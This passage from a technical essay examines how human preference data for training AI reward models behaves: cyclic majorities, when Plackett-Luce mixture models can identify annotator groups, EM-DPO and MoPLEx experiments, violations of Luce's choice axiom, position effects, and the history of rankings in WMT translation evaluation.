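Jiang and colleagues also separate local cycles, which occur within sets of three, from global ones, which occur only in longer loops. They imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. These cycles are local, so the overall ranking is reliable for foods that are far apart in it but not for those next to each other. Global cycles can arise only if some pairs haven't been compared. For example, the study of AI judges arranged six answers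 in a ring and compared only neighbours, so any cyclic part would count as global because no three answers were all compared with one another.

None of these measures distinguishes people whose own preferences are circular from people with transitive preferences who disagree with each other. Populations 3, 4 and 5 have identical pair counts, so every measure computed from those counts is the same for all three.

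### Cycles in judgements of AI responses

No one seems to have published a count of how often people's majority preferences among several replies to one prompt form a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

Researchers who build models for cyclic preferences have instead constructed the cycles themselves. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses separately for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. They collected sets of three responses in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A, with between 216 and 363 examples in each of four test sets. These cycles arise because the quality being judged changes between comparisons, so they don't show that any group of people would disagree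 in this way. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also built their cyclic test data from UltraFeedback. Their reward model has separate consistent and cyclic parts, much like HodgeRank's. With one small base model, it improved results on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23%. A gain of that size is weak evidence that real preferences are cyclic, since the added flexibility could help in other ways.

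The closest human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at sets of three chatbots in which A won most of its comparisons with B, and B won most of its comparisons with C. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept the order A, B, C in 77.29% of these sets. The other 22.71% aren't all cycles, because a ranking fitted to all the votes can contradict a narrow majority even when the majorities are consistent. Users also write their own prompts, so if A was compared with B mostly on coding questions and with C mostly on poetry, the chatbots could form a cycle even if the replies to any single prompt did not.

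Other studies test a different question, whether scores can explain human votes. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Xing found that Arena votes violate the rule that each chatbot has one score. Dong and colleagues estimated how much of a reward model's error on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human votes, came from preferences that no scores could match. This error increased as the model distinguished more finely between responses. But populations 1 and 2 would also fail both tests, even though their majority preferences are transitive and so contain no cycle.

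Most of the datasets described so far can't show whether majority preferences form a cycle. Community Alignment has ten or more people judging some prompts, but it records only their favourites, which don't reveal the majorities between the other responses. No two PRISM participants rated the same reply. The medal rankings of research reports came from two experts per question, and two people with transitive rankings and no ties can't produce a cycle, because they form a majority only where they agree. A direct test would need a few hundred people to rank the same four replies to each of several contested prompts. That would measure all six pairwise majorities for each prompt and show which groups' preferences contributed to any cycle.

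## How many responses must each person rank to reveal groups with different preferences?

If a few hundred people ranked the same four responses, a researcher would know how many submitted each order, but not which people belong to the same group, because members of one group can submit different rankings. To look for groups, statisticians fit a mixture model, which treats the population as several groups, each with its own scores for the responses. Fitting the model always produces groups, but whether they match the real ones depends on how many responses each person ranked and on what the researcher assumes about the responses.

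### How a mixture model finds groups

In a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, each person belongs to one of k groups and produces a ranking from that group's scores. With two groups,

P(ranking) = α × P₁(ranking) + (1 − α) × P₂(ranking)

where α is the first group's share of the population, and P₁ and P₂ are the Plackett-Luce probabilities under the two sets of scores. The researcher sees only the rankings and has to work out α and both sets of scores. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and improves it in rounds.

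Take population 1 from the earlier comparison, which ranked the religious (F), secular (S) and neutral (N) replies. Suppose the first guess is two groups of equal size. The religious group scores F at 0.6, N at 0.3 and S at 0.1, and the secular group has the scores of F and S the other way round. EM first works out how likely each person is to belong to each group:

| Ranking | People | Probability in the religious group | Probability in the secular group | Chance that the person is in the religious group |
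| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F, N, S | 40 | 0.450 | 0.033 | 93% |
| N, S, F | 25 | 0.043 | 0.257 | 14% |
| S, N, F | 35 | 0.033 | 0.450 | 7% |

The 93% is 0.450/(0.450 + 0.033). EM then sets the religious group's new share to the average of the last column over all 100 people, which is 43%. The group's new scores are the ones that best fit the rankings when each F, N, S ranking counts as 0.93 of a person, each N, S, F as 0.14 and each S, N, F as 0.07. The secular group gets the remaining fraction of each person. EM repeats the calculation with the new shares and scores until they stop changing.

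If someone has ranked several candidate sets, EM multiplies the probabilities of all their rankings. One ranking of N, S, F makes the secular group six times as likely as the religious one. A second such ranking makes it 36 times as likely, which raises the chance that the person is secular from 86% to 97%. EM can do this only if the dataset records who made each ranking.

The method is known to settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess. Someone also has to choose the number of groups, k, and the method returns k groups even when people's tastes lie along a continuum. A bigger problem is that two very different sets of groups can fit the same data equally well. The groups are then not identifiable, and adding more people or computing power won't help.

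### Groups that no pair or triple can show

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give a simple example with four responses:

| Ranking | Population 6 | Population 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | 50 | 0 |
| B, A, D, C | 50 | 0 |
| A, B, D, C | 0 | 50 |
| B, A, C, D | 0 | 50 |

In both populations, people split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D, so comparing pairs can't distinguish the populations. Ranking three responses can't either. If we ask people to rank only A, B and C, half of each population answers A, B, C and half answers B, A, C. For each of the other three triples, the two populations also give matching results.

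Suppose A and B are a pair of warm replies and C and D are a pair of curt ones. A and C are religious, and B and D are secular. Population 6 then has a religious camp and a secular camp. Population 7 has no such camps, because everyone in it prefers the religious reply in one pair and the secular reply in the other. Offering users a choice between a religious and a secular chatbot would therefore fit the preferences of population 6 but not those of population 7.

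We can tell the populations apart by having each person either rank all four responses or make two comparisons, A with B and C with D. In those comparisons, everyone in population 6 gives two religious answers or two secular ones, and everyone in population 7 gives one of each. No other two pairs would work, because people disagree only about these two.

### Why rankings of three are too short

People in this example always rank the same responses in the same order. The Plackett-Luce model lets a person's rankings vary, and Zhao and colleagues proved that this makes groups harder to recover. They showed in their first theorem that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses. Two groups therefore require at least four responses, three require six, and four require eight.

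Their proof includes a recipe for populations that look the same. For two groups and three responses, it can produce these:

| Population and group | Share | Score of F | Score of S | Score of N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population 8, larger group | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Population 8, smaller group | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Population 9, larger group | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Population 9, smaller group | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

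F, the religious reply, comes first in 52% of rankings in both population 8 (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) and population 9 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2). It comes second in 29.3% and last in 18.7% in both populations, and S and N are interchangeable. Each of the six possible rankings is therefore as common in one population as in the other. Yet both groups in population 8 like the religious reply best, while a fifth of population 9 likes it least. Even unlimited rankings of these three replies can't show whether that fifth exists.

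Zhao and colleagues also proved that four responses are enough to reveal two groups. They conjecture that 2k responses are enough for any number of groups k, but haven't proved it for three or more.

The first theorem shows only that *some* populations are impossible to tell apart, and the recipe relies on the coincidence that S and N have exactly the same score as each other in every group. Zhao and colleagues therefore also studied generic identifiability, which allows exceptions so rare that scores drawn at random have no chance of being one. They proved that with m responses, where m is at least six, this weaker guarantee holds for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups. (The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial.) That gives two groups for six responses, six for eight, and 24 for ten. A population close to one of the exceptions could still require a huge sample.

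The proof for eight responses divides them into three sets, two with three responses and one with two. In the Plackett-Luce model, a person's orderings of different sets are independent within a given group, so any correlation between them across the population must come from differences between groups. Three such orderings per person are generally enough to identify up to six groups. Nobody therefore has to rank all eight responses at once. Each person can rank two separate sets of three and compare one more pair. If the dataset links each person's answers, they are enough to recover the groups' sizes and their preferences within each set.

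Zhao and colleagues used the theorem to question a 2008 result by Claire Gormley and Brendan Murphy, who fitted a mixture of four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates. With four blocs, the strict guarantee requires at least eight candidates, and the generic guarantee never applies to fewer than six. So a different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extended the results to people who rank only some of the responses. They proved that any of the following can identify two groups:

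- each person's top three, in order
- the top two from some people and pair comparisons from others
- rankings of four responses
- favourites chosen from sets of two, three and four responses

The last result is surprising because each person gives only one answer instead of a ranking. But the researcher needs accurate figures for all these sets, and every set must come from the same fixed collection of responses.

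### When a preference carries over to other responses

The results so far give each response its own score in each group, so we can't use a group's liking for one religious reply to predict how it will score another. Other researchers describe responses by their features, such as how religious, warm or long they are. In a linear model, each person gives every feature a weight, and a response's score is the weighted sum of its features. Each ranking then helps us estimate that person's scores for many other responses.

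One pair comparison per person is still not enough. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with two opposed camps of equal size. Whatever weights the first camp has, the second has their negatives. If the first camp scores F higher than S by x, the second scores it lower by x. Write σ(x) for the Bradley-Terry probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The share of the whole population that picks F is then

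½σ(x) + ½σ(−x) = ½σ(x) + ½(1 − σ(x)) = ½

Every pair of responses splits the population evenly, whatever the camps care about and however strongly they care. Everyone could also be indifferent.

Choosing a favourite from three responses can reveal the difference. Let F count as +1 on religiousness, N as 0 and S as −1, and let the two camps have weights of w and −w:

| Strength of the camps' preferences (w) | Split in every pair | Pick F | Pick N | Pick S |
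| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (indifferent) | 50/50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50/50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 2 | 50/50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

People choose the neutral reply less often as the groups' preferences grow further apart, because it is nobody's favourite. If everyone shared one set of scores, an even split in every pair would mean that all three replies had equal scores, and each would be chosen a third of the time.

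Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. If each person picks one favourite from three responses, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights, however many groups there are, and even if there are no distinct groups. The theorem requires that this distribution not have extremely long tails, a condition that most common distributions meet. Two other conditions are more demanding. The responses' features must be able to vary slightly in every direction, and the responses people see must not depend on their preferences. The last condition fails if devout users write more prompts about religion and judge the replies to their own prompts.

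We inferred the camps because the choices departed from the single Plackett-Luce model, so anything else that causes such a departure could be mistaken for camps. If people rarely chose N because they tend to overlook a bland reply shown beside two vivid ones, the numbers could be the same.

The earlier result from Ge and colleagues also depends on a linear model. They showed that two pairwise comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of tastes, while one reveals only the average. The average is enough to find the response with the highest average score, but a company that also wants to avoid responses that some people love and others hate needs to know how widely tastes vary. A second comparison from each person helps because it shows which preferences go together, as with populations 6 and 7.

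A single comparison is also enough if people say whether their preference is strong. Two camps that care about religion would report many strong preferences between F and S, while two camps that care only about length would report few if the replies were about equally long. The proof assumes that everyone's weights have the same overall size and that everyone uses the same threshold for "strong". Real annotators may differ in either respect, just as they may use a rating slider differently.

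### Why the results differ

These results seem to give different answers to the same question, but they make different assumptions:

| Source | What each person provides | Assumption about responses | What unlimited data would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | A ranking of three | A fixed set, with separate scores in each group | Not always two groups |
| Zhao and colleagues | A ranking of four | A fixed set, with separate scores in each group | Two groups |
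| Chidambaram and colleagues | One favourite from three | Known features that vary freely, with linear scores | The whole distribution |
| Ge and colleagues | One pair comparison | Known features that vary freely, with linear scores | The average |
| Ge and colleagues | Two pair comparisons | Known features that vary freely, with linear scores | The whole distribution |

In the table, a full ranking of three fixed replies isn't enough to reveal the groups, but a favourite of three is enough in the linear model, even though a favourite contains less information than a ranking. This is because people in the linear model choose from many different sets of three. The researcher can make the religious reply slightly less religious, or the neutral one slightly longer, and see how the choices change. Populations 8 and 9 match exactly for one set of replies, but if they followed the linear model,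 they couldn't match for every set.

Real datasets fall between the two situations. Responses vary a great deal, but nobody can adjust each feature of a text separately or list every feature that matters. Reward models learn features from the data, and none of these theorems guarantees that they learn the right ones. I would therefore trust groups more if they appeared both in a feature-based model and among people who had ranked the same few responses.

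Chidambaram and colleagues also consider asking each person for many pair comparisons, and conclude that each person would have to make at least as many as there are features, which could be thousands. That many are needed to learn each individual's weights, but Ge and colleagues show that two per person are enough to learn how weights vary across a population. A company that wants to know which groups exist therefore needs only a few answers from each of many people, while one that wants to personalise its chatbot needs more from each user.

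### Tests with simulated people

Chidambaram and colleagues turned EM into a way of training chatbots, called EM-DPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. EM-DPO trains several copies of the chatbot at once, one for each group. In each round, it works out how well each copy explains each annotator's choices, then retrains every copy on all the choices, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its group. (A further step combines the copies into one chatbot that tries to be fair to every group.)

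The first experiment tested whether favourites from three reveal more than pairs. It used phrases that describe personality, such as "act wild and crazy", and three invented personalities. The first liked phrases about openness and extraversion and disliked neurotic ones. The second was its exact opposite, and the third liked conscientiousness and agreeableness. They made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the simulated people, each of whom made one choice. The table shows how often the best-matching copy preferred the same phrase as each personality:

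| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chatbot for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO with pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO with favourites from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate chatbots, groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

As the theory predicts, using favourites chosen from three responses instead of two improved results for the two opposed personalities. But the improvement was small, and the results were far below those from training with known groups. A favourite from three also carries more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement might have appeared even if pairs could identify the groups. When Chidambaram and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the number of groups, they settled on four, although they had created only three personalities.

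The second experiment used pairs, but each person made 32 choices. The 1,500 simulated people in the training data answered survey questions based on real answers from people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. EM-DPO predicted an average of 73.5% of choices correctly across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single chatbot, though it favoured the chosen answers more strongly. Perhaps one chatbot did nearly as well as four because the countries mostly agreed on which answer was more popular.

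Li and colleagues first tested longer rankings on artificial data. Each response was a list of numbers, and each group ranked responses by a different number in the list. With three or four groups, a model trained on longer rankings assigned people to groups much more accurately than one trained on pairs, which did hardly better than chance even after 100,000 comparisons.

This test requires both learning what the groups want and deciding which group a person belongs to. Even if we knew what three groups wanted, a person's choice from a single pair would often fit two or all three of them. If the groups' preferences were unrelated, our best guess would be right 58% of the time after one pair and 96% after a ranking of four. The model trained on pairs was right only about a third of the time, so it had also failed to learn what the groups wanted. The theorem about fixed responses can't fully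 explain this, because the same few numbers determined every preference. The training method may be part of the reason.

### Adding responses that nobody ranked

If revealing four groups requires rankings of eight responses, a dataset with rankings of four seems inadequate. Li and colleagues try to address this with MoPLEx. Before fitting the mixture, they have a language model write extra responses to each prompt and place them all below the ones that annotators ranked, without ordering the extra responses among themselves. To reduce computation, they calculate exact scores for only a few responses and estimate the rest.

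Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on two datasets, neither of which contains real groups of people. In UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, the "groups" are the AI rater's four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Persona contains pair comparisons from synthetic people, and Li and colleagues used 12 of its demographic profiles.

MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of UltraFeedback rankings to the right criterion, while three mixture methods based on pairs managed about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also put 75.0% of response pairs in the right order. Li and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time:

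| Method | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| MoPLEx | 75.0% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 71.6% |
| No machine-written responses | 70.7% |
| One group instead of four | 65.5% |
| EM-DPO | 59.3% |

Splitting the rankings into pairs lowered MoPLEx's performance by only 3.4 points, and that version still did far better than EM-DPO. Most of MoPLEx's lead therefore comes from something other than its use of whole rankings.

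The machine-written responses added 4.3 points, but they can't have made unidentifiable groups identifiable. Populations 8 and 9, for example, produce the same rankings of F, S and N in the same proportions. Adding a machine-written reply to the bottom of every ranking gives no information about what anyone prefers, so the two sets of rankings stay the same and no method can tell the populations apart.

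Li and colleagues prove that adding responses can make groups identifiable, but their proof covers rankings in which any response can come first, including the machine-written ones. In MoPLEx, the machine-written responses always come last. People would have to judge the extra responses to get the benefit the proof describes.

Placing the extra responses last is also sometimes wrong. When Li and colleagues scored them with models trained on each criterion, just over 81% scored below the existing responses, and none ranked in the top two. The extra responses may help simply by giving the chatbot more examples of poor writing to learn from. Consistent with this, their effect depended on how varied they were. With the least varied ones, accuracy was 70.9%, almost the same as without any.

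On Persona, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.4% when Li and colleagues lengthened the rankings from 20 responses to 26. People had judged only two of the 26 responses, so the increase is limited support for the theory, which requires 24 responses for 12 groups.

The other Persona result, that MoPLEx assigned 57.1% of single comparisons to the right one of 12 profiles, is harder to believe. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so even someone who knew every profile's preferences perfectly could guess only one profile for each outcome. If the profiles were equally common and judged the same material, that person would be right at most 2 times in 12, or 17%. MoPLEx's assignments must have depended on other information, perhaps prompts or responses that differed between profiles. It may have told profiles apart by the text they judged without learning much about what each one prefers.

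### How many people a project would need

The theorems assume unlimited data, and finding identifiable groups can still take an impractical number of people. Ge and colleagues give upper limits on how many people are needed. If each person answers two comparisons, the limit for estimating the spread of tastes grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes four times as many people. Finer details, such as whether tastes form two camps or one broad spread, depend on higher moments of the distribution. For the fourth moment, the limit grows with the square of the number of features if each person answers four comparisons, but with the 14th power if each answers two. With ten features, these factors are 100 and 100 trillion. The true requirement may be much lower than these limits, but asking each person a few more questions looks far more practical than finding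 trillions of people.

We can get more practical figures for the simplest case, in which two equal camps disagree about religious replies and the alternative is that everyone is indifferent. The table shows roughly how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the camps at the usual 5% significance level, if the linear model were true:

| What each person does | Mild camps (w = 0.5) | Stronger camps (w = 1) |
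| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares one pair | Impossible | Impossible |
| Picks a favourite from F, N and S | 2,500 | 210 |
| Ranks F, N and S | 650 | 58 |
| Compares a religious with a secular reply for two prompts | 170 | 21 |

The last design requires the least data because the researcher asks about the disputed issue twice, using different prompts, and checks whether people answer the same way. Changing the prompt prevents people from simply repeating an answer they remember. But the researcher must know in advance what the camps disagree about. When nobody knows that yet, rankings of varied responses are more useful.

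These figures are for detecting two large groups, and describing several smaller ones takes more data. A group that makes up 5% of the population will have only about 50 members among 1,000 annotators. In Li and colleagues' artificial data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 rankings, more groups also required more rankings. Nobody seems to have established how many real annotators are needed to recover groups already known from other evidence.

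Many existing datasets have enough judgements in total but spread them over too many prompts. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 choices, which should be plenty for assigning people to groups. But for most prompts in the dataset, too few people judged the same responses to estimate how common each preference is. Researchers would have to combine choices from different prompts, so their estimates would depend on a model of which features people care about. A new project could avoid this by giving every annotator the same few sets of responses, in addition to sets that vary between annotators.

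## Do people rank responses in the way the Plackett-Luce model assumes?

Most results on mixtures assume that rankings within each group follow the Plackett-Luce model, in which responses are picked one at a time from those remaining, and higher-scored responses are more likely to be picked first. If people rank differently, fitting a mixture model may produce groups that don't exist, and even a model with one group may get the scores wrong.

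The model makes two assumptions. The first is Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. According to *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), a guide to software for fitting the model, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available under this axiom. If people pick the religious reply (F) twice as often as the secular one (S) when shown only those two, the axiom implies that they will still pick F twice as often as S when the neutral reply (N) is added. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

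The second assumption is that a ranking is a series of such choices, with the same scores at every stage. An annotator who has put N first would then choose between F and S with the same odds as someone who saw only F and S.

### Adding a paraphrase

Suppose half of all annotators choose F over S, and what they care about is whether the reply mentions faith. A researcher then adds F′, a paraphrase of F. All three replies now have the same score, so the model predicts that each gets a third of the choices. But the people who wanted a secular reply still want it, and the others have two versions of F to divide their choices between:

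| Reply | Two replies shown | Model's prediction for three | What these people would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| F′ | not shown | 33% | 25% |
| S | 50% | 33% | 50% |

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *RLHF and IIA* with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: dog, cat and feline. Adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less likely to prefer dogs.

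If these annotators rank all three replies, S always comes first or last. The model expects it in the middle a third of the time. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) notes that the rankings the Plackett-Luce model produces centre on a single order, whereas these rankings have two opposite centres. The fitted scores then depend on which part of the data the researcher uses:

| Data used to fit the scores | Predicted chance that S beats F |
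| --- | --- |
| Favourites only | 67% |
| All pairs from the rankings | 50% |
| Whole rankings | 44% |

As in population 1, the methods give different answers, though they would agree if the Plackett-Luce model were true. Only the figure calculated from all pairs matches how people choose when they see F and S alone.

Xu and colleagues showed that this can reverse a reward model's preferences. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. When each of 800 training comparisons contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, because the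 short answer gets about 30% of the choices while the three longer ones split the other 70%, or about 23% each, which makes the short answer look like the best of the four.

This was a single prompt with simulated annotators, but the conditions that caused the failure are common. Developers often build a candidate set by sampling one chatbot several times, and many of its replies will say much the same thing in different words. Xu and colleagues worked out when this does damage in a simple case with two kinds of reply, where people care only about the kind. If the chatbot writes the majority's preferred kind with probability z, and annotators pick a favourite from k replies, training favours the minority's kind whenever the majority is smaller than

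(z − z^k) / (1 − z^k − (1 − z)^k)

Training favours the kind of reply most people prefer only if the majority is larger than that kind's average share of the candidate sets that contain both kinds. For a chatbot that writes secular replies 80% of the time, this threshold is 50% with two replies, 60% with three, 66% with four and 77% with nine. So if 62% of people prefer secular replies, training on pairs would teach the chatbot to write them, but training on favourites from sets of four would teach it to write religious ones. With three or more replies, the threshold rises as the chatbot writes more of the kind the majority prefers.

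Community Alignment recorded each annotator's favourite of four replies, so making those replies varied also protected the dataset from this problem. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each choice into pairs as a possible remedy, but this doesn't help in the example with the paraphrase, because half of the annotators' choices would count as wins for S over F and only a quarter as wins for F over S. Complete rankings do help if the researcher uses all the pairs from each one, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

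Even when annotators only compare pairs, the choice of responses can affect the fitted reward model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one hardly changes the reward function, and shows that a standard way of fitting reward models lacks this property.

### Starting from the best or the worst

The balls in the bag come out best first. An annotator might instead discard the worst reply, then the worst of the rest. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes this reversed model, in which each response's chance of elimination is inversely proportional to its score. With the earlier scores of 0.6 for F, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for N, the elimination weights are 1/0.6, 1/0.3 and 1/0.1, so N goes first with probability 10/15, or 67%. The two procedures give these probabilities:

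| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F, S, N | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| F, N, S | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| S, F, N | 25.7% | 22.2% |
| S, N, F | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| N, F, S | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| N, S, F | 3.3% | 2.8% |

The ranking S, N, F is almost twice as common when people start from the worst item as when they start from the best. According to *Choosing to Rank* (2018), which builds on work by John Yellott, the two procedures give the same probabilities for rankings of three or more items only if every ranking is equally likely.

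However, the two procedures give the same probabilities for every pair. For example, F beats S 67% of the time in both columns. Pair comparisons therefore can't show which procedure people follow, but a few hundred rankings of these three replies could.

People may well use neither procedure. With four replies, it seems natural to pick the best, then the worst, and then order the middle two. A survey method called best-worst scaling asks only for the best and the worst. With four replies, this settles every pair except the middle two, which are often the hardest to separate. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked people how positive or negative words and phrases were, and found that best-worst scaling gave more reliable results than ratings for the same number of annotations. They didn't compare it with full rankings, and short phrases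 are much quicker to read than chatbot replies.

### Context or groups?

A researcher who has complete rankings can check the model without collecting more data. With three responses, the profile has five free numbers and the model has only two, so the model can fail in three independent ways. In population 1, 40 people put F first, 35 put S first and 25 put N first. Under the model, about 42% of the people who put F first should rank N ahead of S, but all 40 did.

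A researcher can test Luce's axiom directly by showing some people responses F and N, showing others F, N and S, and comparing the two groups' odds of choosing F over N. This is manageable for a few responses, but the number of possible sets grows quickly. Four responses form 11 sets of two or more, and nine form 502. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test with a low worst-case error needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. A test for one particular failure, such as the effect of paraphrases, can use a much smaller sample.

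A failed test doesn't show why the model failed. Take the two camps from the earlier example of fitting a mixture. The religious camp scores F, N and S at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the secular camp scores them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The camps are the same size and each follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly:

| Choice | Religious camp | Secular camp | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F, when only F and N are shown | 67% | 25% | 46% |
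| F, when all three are shown | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| N, when all three are shown | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Within each camp, the odds of choosing F over N never change: they are two to one in the religious camp and one to three in the secular camp. But in the whole population, more people choose N than F when those are the only options, and more choose F than N when S is added. The order reverses because some people in the secular camp who would otherwise have picked N choose S.

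As with the bland reply that people might overlook, the same figures could come from a population without camps, for example if the cool secular reply makes the religious one look warmer by contrast. Psychologists call this a context effect. It calls for a different response from the developer than camps would, because it depends partly on which candidates were shown and not only on differences among the users.

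Rankings can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns half of the annotators to compare F with N and the other half to rank all three replies. If there are only camps, 46% of people will prefer F to N in both halves, because a ranking records how everyone orders F and N, including the people whose favourite is S. If S changes how people see F and N, the halves should differ. Distinguishing 46% from 54% takes about 600 people in each half, although a researcher who only wants to know whether context effects are common could spread those people over many prompts.

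Information about annotators can also help explain why the model fails. *Modelling rankings in R* describes a method that divides people into groups by characteristics such as age or religion and fits a separate set of scores to each group. If the model holds within each group but not for everyone together, differences between the groups are the more likely explanation. The method can find only groups that match characteristics the researcher recorded.

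*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) explains why divisive subjects cause problems for the Plackett-Luce model. It shows that the model has the same form as one that medical researchers use for survival times. If we picture the responses as runners who finish in order of rank, the model assumes that the ratio between two runners' chances of finishing in the next moment stays constant throughout the race. A response that some people love and others hate tends to finish either very early or very late, which violates this assumption.

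### What a long ranking does to the answers

The position of a response on the screen can affect its rank. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned and talked with four chatbots side by side, then rated and ranked the conversations. The order was random, so each position should have received 25% of the first places if position had no effect. The first three received between 23.2% and 24.1%, and the last received 28.6%. GPT-4o, playing the same participants in simulated conversations, ranked the chatbot listed first in first place 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2%. Random ordering keeps position from favouring any one chatbot overall, but position still adds noise to individual rankings.

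The lower ranks may also be less reliable, because people care less about them or are tired by the time they reach them. In *Specifying and Testing Econometric Models for Rank-Ordered Data* (1987), the economists Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud let the amount of noise vary from one stage of the ranking to the next. Taking the square root of the scores at the second stage imitates extra noise, so that someone who has put F first puts S ahead of N 63% of the time instead of 75%. A researcher who assumed equal noise at every stage would underestimate the gap between S and N.

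Noise in the lower ranks can look like a mixture of annotator groups, since people with the same favourite may disagree about the rest. The lowest ranks aren't always the noisiest, though. When GPT-4 repeatedly ranked seven responses in Devine's experiment, it was more consistent about the worst response than about the best. Having people repeat whole rankings would show where their answers are least stable.

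Forcing annotators to choose between near-equal responses also adds noise. If three of four replies are near-copies, annotators order three of the six pairs essentially at random, and two annotators with identical values will agree on only 75% of pairs on average. Low agreement can therefore come from a repetitive candidate set. Hwang and colleagues found something similar with research reports, although they allowed ties. Their experts agreed less when the systems that wrote the reports were close in quality, and substantially more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality. This is one reason not to compare their 55.0% agreement with the 68% and 84% they list for two other studies of long answers, which compared fewer systems. The treatment of ties also affects the figures.

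There is little direct evidence about fatigue. Hwang and colleagues' experts took about 90 minutes to assess three reports when they also had to judge relevance, coverage and citations, nearly twice as long as when they only ranked them. Longer tasks presumably make people more tired, but the study didn't measure whether the experts' later rankings were worse.

### Ten years of ranking translations

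The longest experience with ranking machine-written text comes from WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared two ways of judging the entries. Annotators either rated each translation for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) on five-point scales, or ranked up to five translations of a sentence, with ties allowed. To compare the formats fairly, the organisers converted both into pairs and calculated kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

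| Format | Agreement between annotators | Annotators' agreement with themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency ratings | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy ratings | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Rankings | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Rankings did better on both measures, and WMT made them its main method, but agreement didn't improve with experience. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) reports average kappas between annotators of about 0.25 for 2013, when the organisers also hired crowdworkers, and 0.37 for 2014.

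WMT tried direct assessment alongside rankings in 2016 and switched to it the next year. Annotators saw one translation at a time and rated it on a slider from 0 to 100. The two methods ordered the systems similarly, but sliders had practical advantages. A ranking compares a translation only with the others on the screen, so it can't show whether systems have improved since the previous year. The number of pairs of systems to compare also grows much faster than the number of systems. Single ratings also let organisers insert repeated or deliberately damaged translations to identify careless crowdworkers.

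None of this shows that ranking five translations is worse than comparing two at a time. WMT replaced rankings with ratings and did not run the two formats side by side in later years. Translation also has a narrower standard of quality than most chatbot conversations.

### Ratings and preferences from the same people

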